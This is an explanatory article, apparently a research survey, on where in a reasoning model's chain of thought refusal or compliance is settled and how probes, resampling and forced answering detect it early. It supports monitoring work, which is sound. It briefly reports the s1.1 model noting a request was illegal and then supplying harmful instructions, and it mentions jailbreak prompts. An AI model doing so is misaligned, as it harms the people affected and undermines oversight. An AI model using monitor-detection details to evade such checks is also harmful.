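# How Safety-Relevant Decisions Form in a Model's Chain of Thought, and How to Detect Them Before the Answer

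## Where in a reasoning trace a decision could be made

A reasoning model, such as DeepSeek-R1, Qwen3 or one of OpenAI's gpt-oss models, is a large language model trained to write out a long chain of thought, or reasoning trace, before it answers. The trace improves results in mathematics and programming. It also precedes safety-relevant choices, such as whether the model refuses a harmful request, complies with it, or takes a damaging action when it has tools. The outcome is settled somewhere between the user's prompt and the final response. Researchers want to find that point to understand what safety training does to these models, and because a developer who could predict a harmful answer from the first lines of a trace could stop it before anyone received it.

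### How a reasoning model produces text

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it uses all the text so far to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary, which for the gpt-oss models contains 201,088 tokens, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). A sampling procedure then draws one token at random using those probabilities and appends it to the text, and the model runs again. Because the draw is random, the same prompt can lead to quite different texts on different runs.

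In an ordinary chat model, the response comes directly after the prompt. A reasoning model first produces a trace, then a closing marker, then the final response. The same network generates all three, one token at a time. The model sometimes fails to generate the closing marker. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes small Qwen models that, on some prompts, never produced the marker and went on reasoning indefinitely, so the evaluators had to impose a limit of 32,000 tokens.

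Developers can also insert the marker by hand. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) explains that when a trace reaches a length limit, they can add a sentence saying that time is short and the solution must come now, followed by the marker. They can also skip the trace by inserting an empty thinking block. *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?* (2026) notes that the model has been trained to respond directly after such a block, so a single set of weights can serve as a reasoning model or a chat model. Researchers also insert the marker by hand, a method called forced answering, to find out what a model would say if its trace stopped early.

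Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *First Token Matters*, write the whole process as a product of probabilities. With x for the prompt, t for a trace of n tokens and y for the final response, it reads:

P(y, t | x) = P(t₁ | x) × P(t₂ | x, t₁) × … × P(tₙ | x, t₁ … tₙ₋₁) × P(y | x, t)

Chance enters at every factor. The last factor allows the response to depend on both the prompt and the trace, but the formula does not specify how much the trace matters. A model could in principle write a thousand tokens of deliberation and then answer as it would have without them.

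The outcome probability, q, is the probability that the final response will be a refusal, given the text up to some point (the prefix). At the end of the prompt, q is an average over all the traces that might follow. If seven traces in ten lead to refusal 99% of the time, and the other three lead to refusal 2% of the time, then q = 0.7 × 0.99 + 0.3 × 0.02, or about 0.70. Once the model has written one particular trace, q is either 0.99 or 0.02. The initial 0.70 reflects uncertainty about which trace will be sampled, and it need not correspond to anything like hesitation inside the model.

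### Three places where the outcome could settle

Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2026) point out in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* that a chat model has to decide at the boundary between prompt and response whether to refuse, because its first tokens are already the start of "Sorry, I can't" or "Sure, I can". This is slightly too strict, since a response that opens with "I" can still go either way, but a few words usually settle it. A reasoning model is less constrained and could decide at the end of the prompt, at any point during the trace, or at the transition from the trace to the response.

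The end of the prompt is the last position the model processes before it generates any text. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) calls the formatting token at this position the decision site. If the decision to refuse were fully settled there, the trace would not affect it, and every trace from the same prompt would end the same way. But as Yamaguchi and colleagues warn in a footnote, refusing on every run doesn't show that the model decided before the trace. It may reach the same decision during each trace, just as someone who adds up a column of figures gets the same total each time without knowing it in advance.

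The outcome might depend on a single sentence in the trace or shift gradually over many. Researchers have looked specifically at the first token because it is the earliest point that sampling can affect. A human reader can learn little from it, since Yang and colleagues found that most outputs open with words such as "Okay" or "Alright", even when the model later refuses.

A decision could also be made between the trace and the response, at the closing marker and the line breaks around it. These tokens are almost the same every time, but the model performs a full computation at each one and can draw on anything earlier in the text. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (Yin, Leong and colleagues, 2025) therefore examines them separately. A change here would leave no mark in the written reasoning. *Can We Predict Alignment Before Models Finish Thinking?* (Chan, Yong and Bach, 2025) gives an example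 in which the open model s1.1 recognises in its trace that a request is illegal, then supplies the harmful instructions anyway. A reader of that text cannot tell whether the outcome changed at the marker or had been heading towards compliance all along. To find out, researchers need to either repeat the runs or examine the model's internal activity.

### Activations, probes and scores

As a model processes a token, it passes a long list of numbers through a stack of layers. Each layer computes an update and adds it to the list, and this running total is called the residual stream. The list at one layer, for one token, is an activation. gpt-oss-20b has 24 layers and a list of 2,880 numbers, which makes 69,120 numbers per token and about 69 million for a trace of a thousand tokens. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, two other models common in this research, have lists of 4,096 numbers according to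 *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026), which reads activations at the output of each layer.

A decision can be located by its position in the text and by the layer of the model where it forms. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026) looked at layers in a 28-layer chat model and found that, on refused requests, the word "sorry" first became the top prediction at layer 22 or 23. The paper adds that this shows where the word first appears but does not identify the cause of the refusal.

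A linear probe is a small classifier that predicts a label from an activation. It multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and squeezes the sum into a value between 0 and 1:

p = σ(w · h + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Here h is the activation, and training sets the weights w and the constant b. For an activation of only two numbers, 2 and −1, with weights 1.5 and 0.5 and a constant of −1, the sum is 3 − 0.5 − 1 = 1.5, and the probe outputs 0.82, an estimated 82% chance of refusal. Researchers train the probe on activations from runs whose outcome they already know. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) trained a separate probe for each combination of sampled layer and text position, starting just before the first token of the trace. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) uses a simpler method for yes-or-no questions. This method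 subtracts the average activation of the "no" cases from that of the "yes" cases and checks how closely a new activation points in the resulting direction. Both methods need access to the model's internals, which is one reason most of this research uses open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download.

Researchers judge a probe, or any other detector, by counting its hits and errors. For example, a detector might be run on 200 traces, 50 ending in a harmful response and 150 in a refusal, and raise 60 alarms, 40 of them correct.

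- The false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases that set off an alarm: 20 out of 150, or 13%.
- F1 combines precision (40 of the 60 alarms were right) with recall (the detector caught 40 of the 50 harmful cases) into their harmonic mean, here 0.73.
- AUROC is the chance that a random harmful case gets a higher score than a random harmless one. If two harmful cases score 0.9 and 0.4 and two harmless ones score 0.6 and 0.2, the harmful case wins in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

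F1 has no such fixed value for guessing. Chan and colleagues count safe responses as the positive class, and their baseline guesses "safe" as often as safe responses occur in the training data. This baseline gets an F1 of 0.27 on one benchmark, so an F1 of 0.5 there is well above chance.

### What "the model has decided" can mean

People use the phrase for at least three different things, and much of the disagreement about early decisions comes from sliding between them.

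Saying that a decision has been made by some point in the trace may mean that an observer who has seen only the trace up to that point can predict the final response. Whether the prediction succeeds depends on the observer as much as on the model, and it can succeed without detecting a decision. Models usually refuse requests about bombs, for example, so a detector that only recognises the topic will do well. *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) notes that a linear probe tests whether information is present in the activations, regardless of whether the model uses it. *Why2Speak* (2026) cautions that a probe at the end of a trace may only detect what the trace has just stated.

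It may also mean that the outcome is locked: q is so close to 0 or 1 that the model reaches the same outcome however often it continues from that prefix. Researchers check this by resampling, which means letting the model continue from the prefix many times. Being able to extract an answer early is a weaker condition. For arithmetic problems, *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) distinguishes between a model that can give the correct result when asked at some point in the trace and one whose result stays correct at every later point tested. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) gives a name to the step after which the probability of the final answer hardly changes, although the trace may continue long afterward.

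The third meaning is that some internal state causes the outcome, so changing that state would change the outcome. Only an intervention can show this. For example, Esakkiraja and colleagues compute the average difference v between activations that precede a tool call and those that do not. They then add a multiple of v to the activations during generation, h′ = h + αv, and check whether the model's action changes.

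The three can differ, for example when a man asks a model how to read his girlfriend's messages without her knowing. The table shows two traces from this prompt, with invented numbers. The last column gives the result of erasing, at that point in the text, the internal signal the probe relies on.

| Prefix ends at | Refusals in 100 continuations | Probe's estimate of refusal | Refusals in 100 after erasing the signal |
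|---|---|---|---|
| The end of the prompt | 90 | 0.93 | 40 |
| Trace A: "This would invade her privacy, so I should decline." | 100 | 0.97 | 99 |
| Trace B: "They share a phone plan, so I can explain the settings." | 2 | 0.60 | 1 |

At the end of the prompt, refusal is predictable and the signal helps to cause it, but the outcome is not yet fixed, since ten runs in a hundred end in compliance. After the sentence in trace A, the outcome is fixed and the probe predicts it correctly, yet erasing the signal has almost no effect. The written sentence is enough by itself because the model processes its own earlier text at every step. In trace B, the outcome is fixed as compliance while the probe still points towards refusal, perhaps because it responds to the topic of the request. A researcher using only the probe would date the decision to before the trace began, while one using resampling would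 date it to the quoted sentences.

Something like the first row occurs in real models. Reblitz-Richardson found a refusal-related signal in gpt-oss-20b while the model was still processing the prompt, but could still turn compliance into refusal, and some refusals into compliance, by inserting reasoning at the start of the trace. The samples were tiny, with seven requests in one direction and ten in the other.

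### Why refusal, and what it leaves out

Most of the research concerns refusal, largely because refusal is easy to recognise. A response either says something like "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that" or attempts the task. Test prompts are also plentiful. Yamaguchi and colleagues assembled 1,946 distinct prompts from five existing benchmarks, and such benchmarks often come with an automatic evaluator. The one they used, StrongREJECT, uses the prompt and the final response but not the trace. It returns a score from 0 to 1 based on whether the model refused and, if not, how specific and convincing its help was. Chan and colleagues convert scores of this kind into safe or unsafe labels with a cut-off at 0.5.

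Classifying responses as either refusal or compliance is convenient, but some responses are neither. Yin and colleagues call refusal a canonical metric for safety, but they leave fake refusals and ambiguous answers out of their analysis. This excludes responses that apologise and then give away half of the method, whose traces are probably among the most interesting to examine.

Decisions can have more serious consequences in agents, which are models that act through tools such as a web browser or a command line. According to OpenAI, the gpt-oss models can interleave tool calls with their reasoning, so a harmful action may come in the middle of a trace, well before the final response. Each call follows its own stretch of reasoning, and each result that a tool returns adds text the model did not write, which may lead it to reconsider a decision that seemed settled.

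Labels are also harder to get. Esakkiraja and colleagues study about the simplest agent decision, whether to call a tool at all, and a benchmark supplies the correct choice for each request. Whether a given call does harm is harder to label, because it depends on the instructions and on what happened earlier. Deleting log files, for example, may be routine maintenance or a way to hide something. With refusal, the harm is usually in the user's request, where a probe can find it before the trace starts. But an agent can do damage during an innocent task, and then the prompt may contain nothing to detect.

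## Measuring when an outcome becomes fixed

Researchers look for the point where an outcome becomes fixed by cutting a finished trace at successive points and, from each cut, either letting the model continue reasoning or making it answer immediately. The two methods can give very different results on the same text, so a claim about how early a model decides depends heavily on which one the researchers used.

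### Resampling and forced answering

Resampling a trace takes four steps.

1. The researcher splits the trace into sentences, or into single tokens for a finer picture.
2. The model receives the prompt and the first i sentences and continues to the end of a final response. It does this many times, with the sampling settings that produced the original trace.
3. A classifier labels each final response, for example as refusal or compliance.
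4. The share of refusals is the estimate of q, the outcome probability, after sentence i.

Doing this for every i gives a curve that starts at q₀, the value at the end of the prompt, and reaches 0 or 1 once the response is complete. *Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar and colleagues, 2025) sampled 100 continuations at every sentence of 20 traces. The traces came from a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, distilled from DeepSeek-R1, working on ten mathematics problems that it solves between 25% and 75% of the time. The paper treats the model as having converged once more than 98% of continuations give the same answer, which is a workable test for a locked prefix.

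Bigelow, Zur and colleagues (2026), in *Forking Fast*, use a more thorough version. At each position, they take every next token to which the model assigns at least 5% probability, sample continuations from each, and weight the results by the token's probability. A rare but consequential word then gets its own set of continuations, even if ordinary sampling might never produce it.

Forced answering uses the same prefixes. After the inserted closing marker, the researcher usually adds a phrase such as "Therefore, the final answer is" and records what the model writes next. *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (2026) describes the result as a trajectory of answers A₀, A₁, …, Aₙ, where A₀ is the answer with no reasoning. Sampling is often unnecessary because, on multiple-choice questions, researchers can read each option's probability directly from the model, as *Reasoning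 Theater* (2026) does. Refusal is harder to measure this way because a phrase that announces an answer pushes the model towards giving one. A researcher would have to insert the marker alone and classify the whole response.

### Why the two methods disagree

Forced answering measures the answer the model would give if it stopped now, while resampling measures the answer it would reach if it continued without interference. Forcing also interrupts the model at points where it would rarely stop by itself, such as the middle of a calculation.

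Wang and Zhu (2026), in *The Detection-Extraction Gap*, ran both methods, free continuation and forced answering, on the same prefixes. They cut Qwen3-32B's traces on 500 mathematics problems after the first tenth. At least six of eight free continuations reached the correct answer for 70% of the problems, but forcing produced it for only 34%. For gpt-oss-120b, the figures were 92% and 22%. The wrong forced answers tend to look like unfinished work. When asked for 1 − 2 + 3 − 4 + … + 99 − 100, Qwen3 reached the correct answer, −50, in all eight free continuations but wrote 50 when forced. On another problem, its forced answer was the result of the first step of a nested calculation. The gap between the methods shrank from 54 percentage points at a tenth of the trace to under 5 at seven tenths, where an answer is more natural to write next.

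Wang and Zhu take this to mean that the model knows the answer before it can say it. Their own control experiment suggests something duller. On these problems, eight fresh attempts with no prefix at all did almost as well as eight continuations from the 10% prefix. The model could simply solve most of the problems, and the first tenth of a trace had not stopped it from doing so. (On harder science questions the prefix did matter: fresh attempts scored 14 to 20 points lower than their method of stopping early and taking a vote among continuations.)

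Forced answers can also change when the eventual outcome does not. In *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments*, Zhou, Rong and Lin (2026) took 90 prefixes at which a small distilled model already gave the correct answer to a mathematics problem when forced. They then inserted a sentence into the trace that claimed to have found an error and named a wrong answer. When forced to answer immediately afterwards, the model was correct in 32.2% of cases and gave the planted answer in 64.4%. When allowed to continue reasoning, it was correct in 93.6%, compared with 94.4% without the planted sentence. Forced answers alone would have suggested that the outcome had changed, although the model usually went on to check the planted claim and reject it.

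Bogdan and colleagues point out a related problem. Suppose a model always recalls a fact it needs for its answer, but only late in the trace. Answers forced at any earlier sentence will be wrong, so the curve will show the outcome becoming fixed at the recall, even though an earlier choice of plan had already made that recall inevitable.

How researchers get an answer from a truncated chain of thought also affects accuracy, even when the reasoning up to the cut is identical. *VERS* (2026) let a model reason until four forced answers in a row agreed, which took a median of about 540 tokens. Returning that answer gave 39.5% accuracy. Ending the reasoning at the same point and letting the model write a normal response gave 49.4%, presumably because the model could do a little more working in the response.

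### Available answers and stable answers

An answer is available at a given prefix of the chain of thought if the model gives it when forced to answer there. It is stable if the model also gives it when forced to answer at every later prefix. Some papers use "commitment" to mean availability, and others use it to mean stability. *Drop the Act* (2026) places the commitment point at the first prefix whose forced answer is correct and labels everything after it performative. *When Does a Language Model Commit?* (2026) instead measures when the model's preference among a fixed set of answers stops changing, before it has written any of them.

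The choice of definition can move the measured point of commitment from one end of the trace to the other. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* applies both tests to versions of Olmo-3-7B, an open model, on additions of four- and six-digit numbers. Many of the models could give the right sum straight after the prompt. Accuracy then dropped sharply once the reasoning began, stayed low or erratic through the middle, and recovered near the end. Halfway through the trace, between 0 and 18.8% of the trajectories were stably correct, depending on which version wrote the trace and which one answered. At 80% of the trace, the highest figure was still only 44.4%. Many of these models therefore committed before the reasoning began by the first definition, but most committed near the end or not at all by the second.

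The drop in the middle may come from where the trace was cut off rather than from the model losing the answer. A trace that ends after "write down 0, carry over 1" can prompt the model to give a partial result, much as the half-finished sum prompted 50.

Stability also has a weakness, because a researcher can establish it only from a finished trace. An answer that never changed in one run might have changed in another. If q is 0.9 at some prefix, nine in ten continuations end the same way, and each of those may look settled from that point on. In the *VERS* experiment, the four matching answers also looked settled, yet returning them was 13.7 points less accurate than letting the model finish.

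### How far the outcome probability can move

The outcome probability obeys a simple law. Suppose that the model has written t sentences and that s is a possible next one. Then

qₜ = Σ P(s | prefix) × q(prefix + s)

where the sum runs over all possible next sentences. Just as q at the end of the prompt is an average over all traces, each later value is an average over the possible next sentences. So q may jump up or down, but its expected change is always zero. Mathematicians call such a sequence a martingale. If an observer could tell that q was about to rise, the present value would be too low and should already include the rise.

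This fixes how much movement there can be in total. For any single step, the expected squared change equals the expected fall in q(1 − q), which is the variance of a yes-or-no outcome with probability q:

E[(qₜ₊₁ − qₜ)²] = E[qₜ(1 − qₜ)] − E[qₜ₊₁(1 − qₜ₊₁)]

If we sum over all the steps, including those of the final response, every term on the right cancels except the first and the last. The last term is zero because the outcome is known by then, so the expected squared changes sum to q₀(1 − q₀).

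Suppose a model refuses a request half the time, so that q₀ = 0.5 and the total expected squared movement of q is 0.25. Suppose also that one sentence in the trace has two equally likely versions, "I should decline", which raises q to 0.95, and "this seems fine", which lowers it to 0.05. Either version moves q by 0.45, so this sentence contributes 0.45² = 0.2025, or 81% of the total, leaving 0.0475 for the rest of the trace and the response. If the same total were spread evenly over 100 sentences, each would typically move q by only 0.05. Both patterns are consistent with the law, so finding out which one a model follows requires measurement. A long series of large reversals cannot be the normal case, however, because a trace that starts from 0.5 can contain on average at most 25 sentences that move q by 0.1 or more. For a trace that starts from 0.95, as with a request that the model nearly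 always refuses, the average is below five.

Economists use the same comparison, between how much beliefs move and how much uncertainty falls, to test whether people revise their beliefs sensibly. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) applies this test to AI agents. Unlike an agent's beliefs, the outcome probability cannot fail the test, because it is defined by the model's own sampling. An apparent failure therefore points to a flaw in the measurement.

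The law depends on how the trace is sampled. It fails when a researcher inserts a sentence, as Zhou and colleagues did, and when the model always picks the most likely token, since the trace is then no longer a random draw. It also fails among traces selected by their outcome. For example, among runs that ended in refusal, q must rise on average from q₀ to 1.

Forced answers obey no such law. Zhou and colleagues prove that the gap between the two measures at any prefix reflects the drift still to come. With f for the probability that a forced answer has the outcome in question,

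fₜ − qₜ = −(expected total change in f from here to the end)

provided that the two measures agree at the end, when the model has finished. They give the example of two traces that both have a 50% chance of ending correctly. In one the current answer is right with probability 0.75, and in the other with probability 0.25. The first is expected to get worse and the second to improve, although q is the same for both. For answers that are already correct, Zhou and colleagues found the drift to be small. From 379 prefixes where the forced answer was right, continuing lost 3.6 points of accuracy on average, and in 348 of them all four continuations kept the answer.

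### Sampling error and cost

An estimate of q from n continuations has a standard error of √(q(1 − q)/n). At q = 0.5, this is about 0.16 for 10 continuations and 0.05 for 100. Bigelow and colleagues compared separate batches of samples and confirmed that the disagreement between them shrank almost exactly in proportion to 1/√n.

Wang and Zhu used eight continuations per prefix and state that the estimate is within 0.25 of the true value, q, at least 91% of the time. The inequality they cite guarantees only 26%. The exact figure depends on q, and is 93% at q = 0.5 but 84% at q = 0.4. Eight samples let a researcher distinguish an outcome that occurs nearly always from one that occurs about half the time, but not much else.

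Unanimous continuations also don't prove that the outcome is fixed. If all 20 sampled continuations end in refusal, q could still be as low as 0.86 at the 95% confidence level. If all 100 do, it could be as low as 0.97. When the other outcome is a harmful answer, a 3% chance of it may be too high to call the prefix locked.

Noise affects the search for jumps most. The difference between two neighbouring estimates includes the error in both, so with 10 continuations at q = 0.5 it has a standard error of 0.22. When the differences are squared and summed over 100 sentences, noise adds about 5 to the total, twenty times the 0.25 that the true curve can contribute. Even with 100 continuations per sentence, noise adds twice as much as the true curve can. Measuring how much a single sentence contributed therefore requires correcting for this noise or sampling far more heavily.

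Sampling many continuations requires far more tokens than forced answering. The traces that Bogdan and colleagues studied averaged 144 sentences and 4,208 tokens. Sampling 100 continuations from each sentence, with half the trace left to write on average, would take about 30 million tokens per trace. Forcing one answer of at most 64 tokens at each of the same 144 places would take fewer than 10,000. Bigelow and colleagues generated 1.77 billion tokens to map 100 multiple-choice questions on two eight-billion-parameter models.

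They also tested ways to reduce the computation needed. Their method looks for places where the outcome distribution changes abruptly, treats the distribution as nearly constant between them, and pools the samples within each stretch. Combined with sampling at fewer positions, this cut the computation to about an eighth with a small loss of accuracy. But these shortcuts work least well around sharp changes, which are the places of most interest. The error there more than doubled when they sampled every sixteenth token instead of every fourth, and for the largest changes the pooled estimate was slightly worse than the raw one.

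### Why an average can look gradual

With hundreds of samples per position, Bigelow and colleagues found that most curves were flat or drifted slowly, except at a few points where the distribution shifted suddenly, sometimes after one token. The earlier paper that introduced their method, *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* (2024), described the same pattern. With 20 samples per position, they could not tell by eye which jumps were real.

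Averaging over many traces reduces the noise, but it also hides the jumps. Consider four traces that all end in refusal. In each one q starts at 0.5 and jumps straight to 1, after sentence 20 in the first trace and after sentences 40, 60 and 80 in the others. The average rises from 0.5 to 1 in four steps of 0.125. With a hundred such traces jumping at scattered places, the average looks like a smooth slope, even though each trace has a single jump. Averaging can also make a probe's accuracy or the share of locked prefixes appear to rise steadily along the trace. A gradual average is therefore no evidence of whether the outcome forms gradually or abruptly in any single trace. Determining that requires well-sampled curves of individual traces.

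Differences in trace length also distort averages. Accuracy among traces still running often falls as they get longer, which can happen even when further reasoning improves the answers. Zhou and colleagues separated the change within traces from the change in which traces remained. For a 7-billion-parameter model, accuracy among the unfinished traces fell by 4.4 points between 2,048 and 4,096 tokens. The traces that continued improved by 20.0 points, but easy problems finished early, and their absence lowered the average by 24.4 points. If refusals took fewer tokens than compliant answers, a plot of refusal probability by token position would slope downwards for the same reason, even if no trace switched from refusing to complying.

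### The commitment boundary

One way to avoid the averaging problem is to find the largest jump in each trace separately. This is risky with resampling, because at 10 continuations per sentence, noise alone would produce a largest jump of around 0.5 in a long trace. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* instead uses forced answering and reads the model's confidence directly from its probabilities, which avoids sampling noise. It studies gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3-14B and Google's gemma-4-26B on MATH-500 and AIME 2025 (competition mathematics), ZebraLogic (deduction puzzles) and GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science).

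They first dropped every trace whose question the model could answer correctly without reasoning, and every trace that raised the model's confidence in the correct answer by less than 0.5. Because the measure depends on the answer's first token, they also dropped traces in which a different answer began with the same token as the final one, as 420 and 49 both begin with 4. This filter removed about 9% of traces overall, but 57% of gemma's traces on AIME.

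For the remaining traces, they forced an answer after every sentence and recorded the confidence pᵢ, the probability of the answer's first token. The commitment boundary is the sentence with the largest gain, pᵢ − pᵢ₋₁. Every trace has a boundary by definition, even if confidence rises evenly, so the evidence for abrupt commitment is the size of the gain. Across 3,119 traces from gpt-oss-20b, the median ratio of the largest gain to the second largest was 4.6. After most sentences, confidence was also close to either its level without reasoning or its final level. In all the traces they examined, confidence stayed above the midpoint between those two levels after the boundary, so in these traces the answer became available and stable at nearly the same point.

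The paper is not quite consistent about what pᵢ refers to. The main text treats it as confidence in whatever answer comes out, and an appendix treats it as confidence in the model's final answer. Under the main text's definition, a sudden rise in confidence in a wrong interim answer could count as the boundary. At least in the AIME traces that the researchers used for a further test, the prefix up to the boundary always reproduced the final answer.

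The position of the boundary depended more on the model than on the task. Gemma often reached it after 13 to 23% of its tokens, and gpt-oss-20b after 43 to 68%. In some traces, the model made confident guesses before the boundary and later dropped them. These traces were more than twice as long as those that went straight to the final answer. Sentences opening with "wait" or "but" were about as common after the boundary as before it, so a reader who took them as signs that the outcome was still open would often be wrong.

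To check whether the text after the boundary mattered, the researchers altered numbers in AIME traces from gpt-oss-20b by up to 5 in either direction and forced the model to answer again. The model kept its answer in 61% of runs when they changed 20% of the numbers before the boundary, and in 95% when they changed 20% of those after it. When they changed 50% of the numbers, the rates were 27% for changes before the boundary and 72% for changes after it.

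The comparison is somewhat uneven because, in the runs with early changes, the researchers also removed everything after the boundary, which left the model no intact later reasoning to recover from. Heavy damage to the supposedly idle part of the trace also left only 72% of answers the same, changing more than a quarter of them. The model evidently still processes that text, even if the text normally doesn't change its answer. The researchers caution against calling the later reasoning useless.

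Forcing an answer after every sentence is too slow for live use, so a trained probe finds the boundary from activations instead. The probe takes the activations at the end of each recent sentence, combines them with learned weights, and classifies the current sentence as having no guess, an interim guess or the final guess. The boundary counts as detected when two sentences in a row are classified as having the final guess. The probe was trained on half of the MATH-500 traces and tested on others.

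| Model | Detected, MATH-500 | Fired too early, MATH-500 | Detected, other benchmarks | Fired too early, other benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 92% | 6% | 69–97% | 3–20% |
| gemma-4-26B | 62% | 16% | 98–99% | 0% |
| Qwen3-14B | 98% | 2% | 78–98% | 0–21% |

The probe identified the exact sentence much less often, in 4 to 27% of MATH-500 traces, and usually fired late. The low figure for gemma is puzzling because an appendix reports 95% detection for the chosen probe on the same benchmark, and the paper does not explain the difference. Stopping gpt-oss-20b at the first "final" verdict kept 89% of its full accuracy on MATH-500 and saved 39% of the tokens. Waiting for five consecutive "final" verdicts kept 98% of the accuracy and saved 26% of the tokens.

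All of this work uses mathematics, logic and science questions rather than safety decisions, which affects both the results and the method. A capable model tends to reach the one correct answer to a mathematics problem whatever route it takes, but nothing in a borderline request determines whether the model will refuse. The selection of traces would also have to change for refusals. A filter that drops cases where the trace makes no difference would remove every request that the model refuses just as firmly with an empty trace, and those are the requests where the decision is most likely to come before the reasoning.

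## When the choice to refuse is settled

Two 2026 studies measured when reasoning models settle whether to refuse, and their conclusions seem to conflict. Yamaguchi and colleagues conclude that the reasoning trace influences the outcome. Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, conclude that refusal is largely predictable before any visible reasoning and that the later trace rarely changes it. Different prompts explain much of the disagreement, as does ambiguity about what it means to predict a refusal. The choice of models can't explain it, because both studies include gpt-oss-20b and Qwen3-8B.

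### Holding the trace fixed

To test whether the prompt alone determines the outcome, Yamaguchi and colleagues generated five traces for each prompt and five responses from each finished trace, for up to 25 responses per prompt. They added 500 borderline requests to their 1,946 prompts for this test because some models, especially gpt-oss-20b, refused so many of the originals. The StrongREJECT evaluator scored every response from 0 (refusal) to 1 (full and specific compliance).

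For each prompt, the paper compared the standard deviation of all the scores with the average standard deviation among responses that share a trace. Suppose a prompt has two traces, one that always ends in refusal and one that always ends in full compliance. The overall standard deviation is 0.5, but within each trace it is zero, so the choice of trace accounts for all the variation in scores. If the two figures were equal, the choice of trace would account for none of it.

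| Model | Mean score | Standard deviation, same prompt | Standard deviation, same prompt and trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.62 | 0.212 | 0.108 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.65 | 0.230 | 0.118 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.48 | 0.105 | 0.065 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.23 | 0.045 | 0.003 |

The top three are distilled models, which learned to reason largely by imitating a larger model. The two DeepSeek distillations were trained on about 800,000 samples from DeepSeek-R1. OpenAI trained gpt-oss-20b with reinforcement learning, including deliberative alignment, which teaches a model to reason about written safety policies in its trace.

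The last two columns use samples of different sizes, so part of each drop would have appeared even if the traces had made no difference. For example, if one of a prompt's 25 responses complies in full and the rest refuse, the standard deviation of all 25 scores is 0.196. Four of the five traces have a standard deviation of zero and the fifth has 0.4, so the average is 0.08, which is 59% lower. On prompts where nearly all the responses agree, this effect could produce the drops of 38 to 49% in the distilled models, but the 93% drop in gpt-oss-20b is far larger than it could explain.

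Individual prompts give better evidence for the distilled models. Every model had some prompts whose scores had a standard deviation near 0.5 overall but near zero within each trace. On an evenly split prompt, the difference in sample size would lower the standard deviation only from about 0.49 to 0.43. For one request about identity theft, the researchers sampled ten responses from each of five finished traces from the distilled Llama model. The average scores for the five traces were 0, 1, 0, 1 and 0, with no variation within any trace.

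Once gpt-oss-20b finishes its chain of thought, its choice to refuse or comply is almost entirely settled. The DeepSeek distillations' responses still vary noticeably at that point, although some of that variation may have little to do with refusal. StrongREJECT scores a vague answer lower than a detailed one, even when both comply.

### How much the first sentence decides

Yamaguchi and colleagues looked for where in the trace the outcome takes shape by resampling ten continuations from every sentence, in the distilled Llama model and gpt-oss-20b. For each model, they used 32 prompts with a standard deviation of at least 0.43 overall and an average of at most 0.03 within a trace. With five complete traces, these thresholds in effect require a split of two against three, since one trace that differs from the other four gives only 0.40. They therefore select prompts on which the choice of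 trace matters about as much as it can.

In the distilled Llama model, the outcome usually became fixed early, often after the first sentence. In gpt-oss-20b, the variation among continuations, averaged over 32 prompts, shrank gradually along the trace. Averaging could hide sharp jumps in single traces. The individual traces the paper shows also change gradually, but they come from only three prompts, with ten continuations per point. The contrast between the models is therefore more reliable than the exact shape of the gpt-oss-20b curve.

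The researchers then took opening sentences from the Llama model's own traces and generated 15 continuations from each. They report results for 28 openings to six prompts. Ten describe a user or someone else as asking for or wanting the material, and all ten led to mean scores of 0.07 or less. Sixteen take up the request as the writer's own task, and their mean scores ranged from 0.18 to 0.99. The paper treats the sentences as close in meaning. They are close in topic, but they differ in whose request it is. Perhaps a description of someone else's request is more naturally followed by a judgement of that request, and the start of a task by work on the task.

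Even in these examples, the first sentence often leaves the outcome open. Only 13 of the 28 openings gave a mean score within 0.05 of 0 or 1. We can use the law for q, the outcome probability, to roughly estimate how much the first sentence contributes. If we treat the scores as probabilities of compliance and each prompt's openings as equally likely, the first sentence accounts for between about half and 84% of the total expected squared movement in q. That is a lot for one sentence, though the researchers may have picked prompts that show the effect well.

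The same openings had broadly similar effects on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. Yamaguchi and colleagues suggest that both models inherited the association from their shared teacher, DeepSeek-R1, but they didn't test the openings on DeepSeek-R1 or on a model with a different teacher. If a model with a different teacher reacted the same way, the effect would have more to do with the sentences than with distillation.

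They speculate that a model trained to imitate traces may learn to write text that looks like deliberation without learning to deliberate. This would fit the contrast with gpt-oss-20b, but the paper acknowledges that the two models also differ in size and safety training. The Llama model's trace still affects its refusals after the opening. In *Beyond a Single Direction*, Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026) intervened on the same model and found that its refusals depend on the written trace as well as on its activations.

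### Predicting refusal from the first token

Ri and colleagues looked for the outcome in the models' activations instead. They studied Qwen3-8B, Olmo-3-7B-Think, Phi-4-Reasoning and gpt-oss-20b on 2,500 harmful prompts and 6,750 benign ones. Four fifths of the harmful prompts were jailbreaks, requests worded to get past safety training. The benign prompts came from benchmarks designed to provoke unnecessary refusals. The researchers generated one trace and response per prompt. Four classifiers judged each response, and it counted as a refusal only if at least three agreed.

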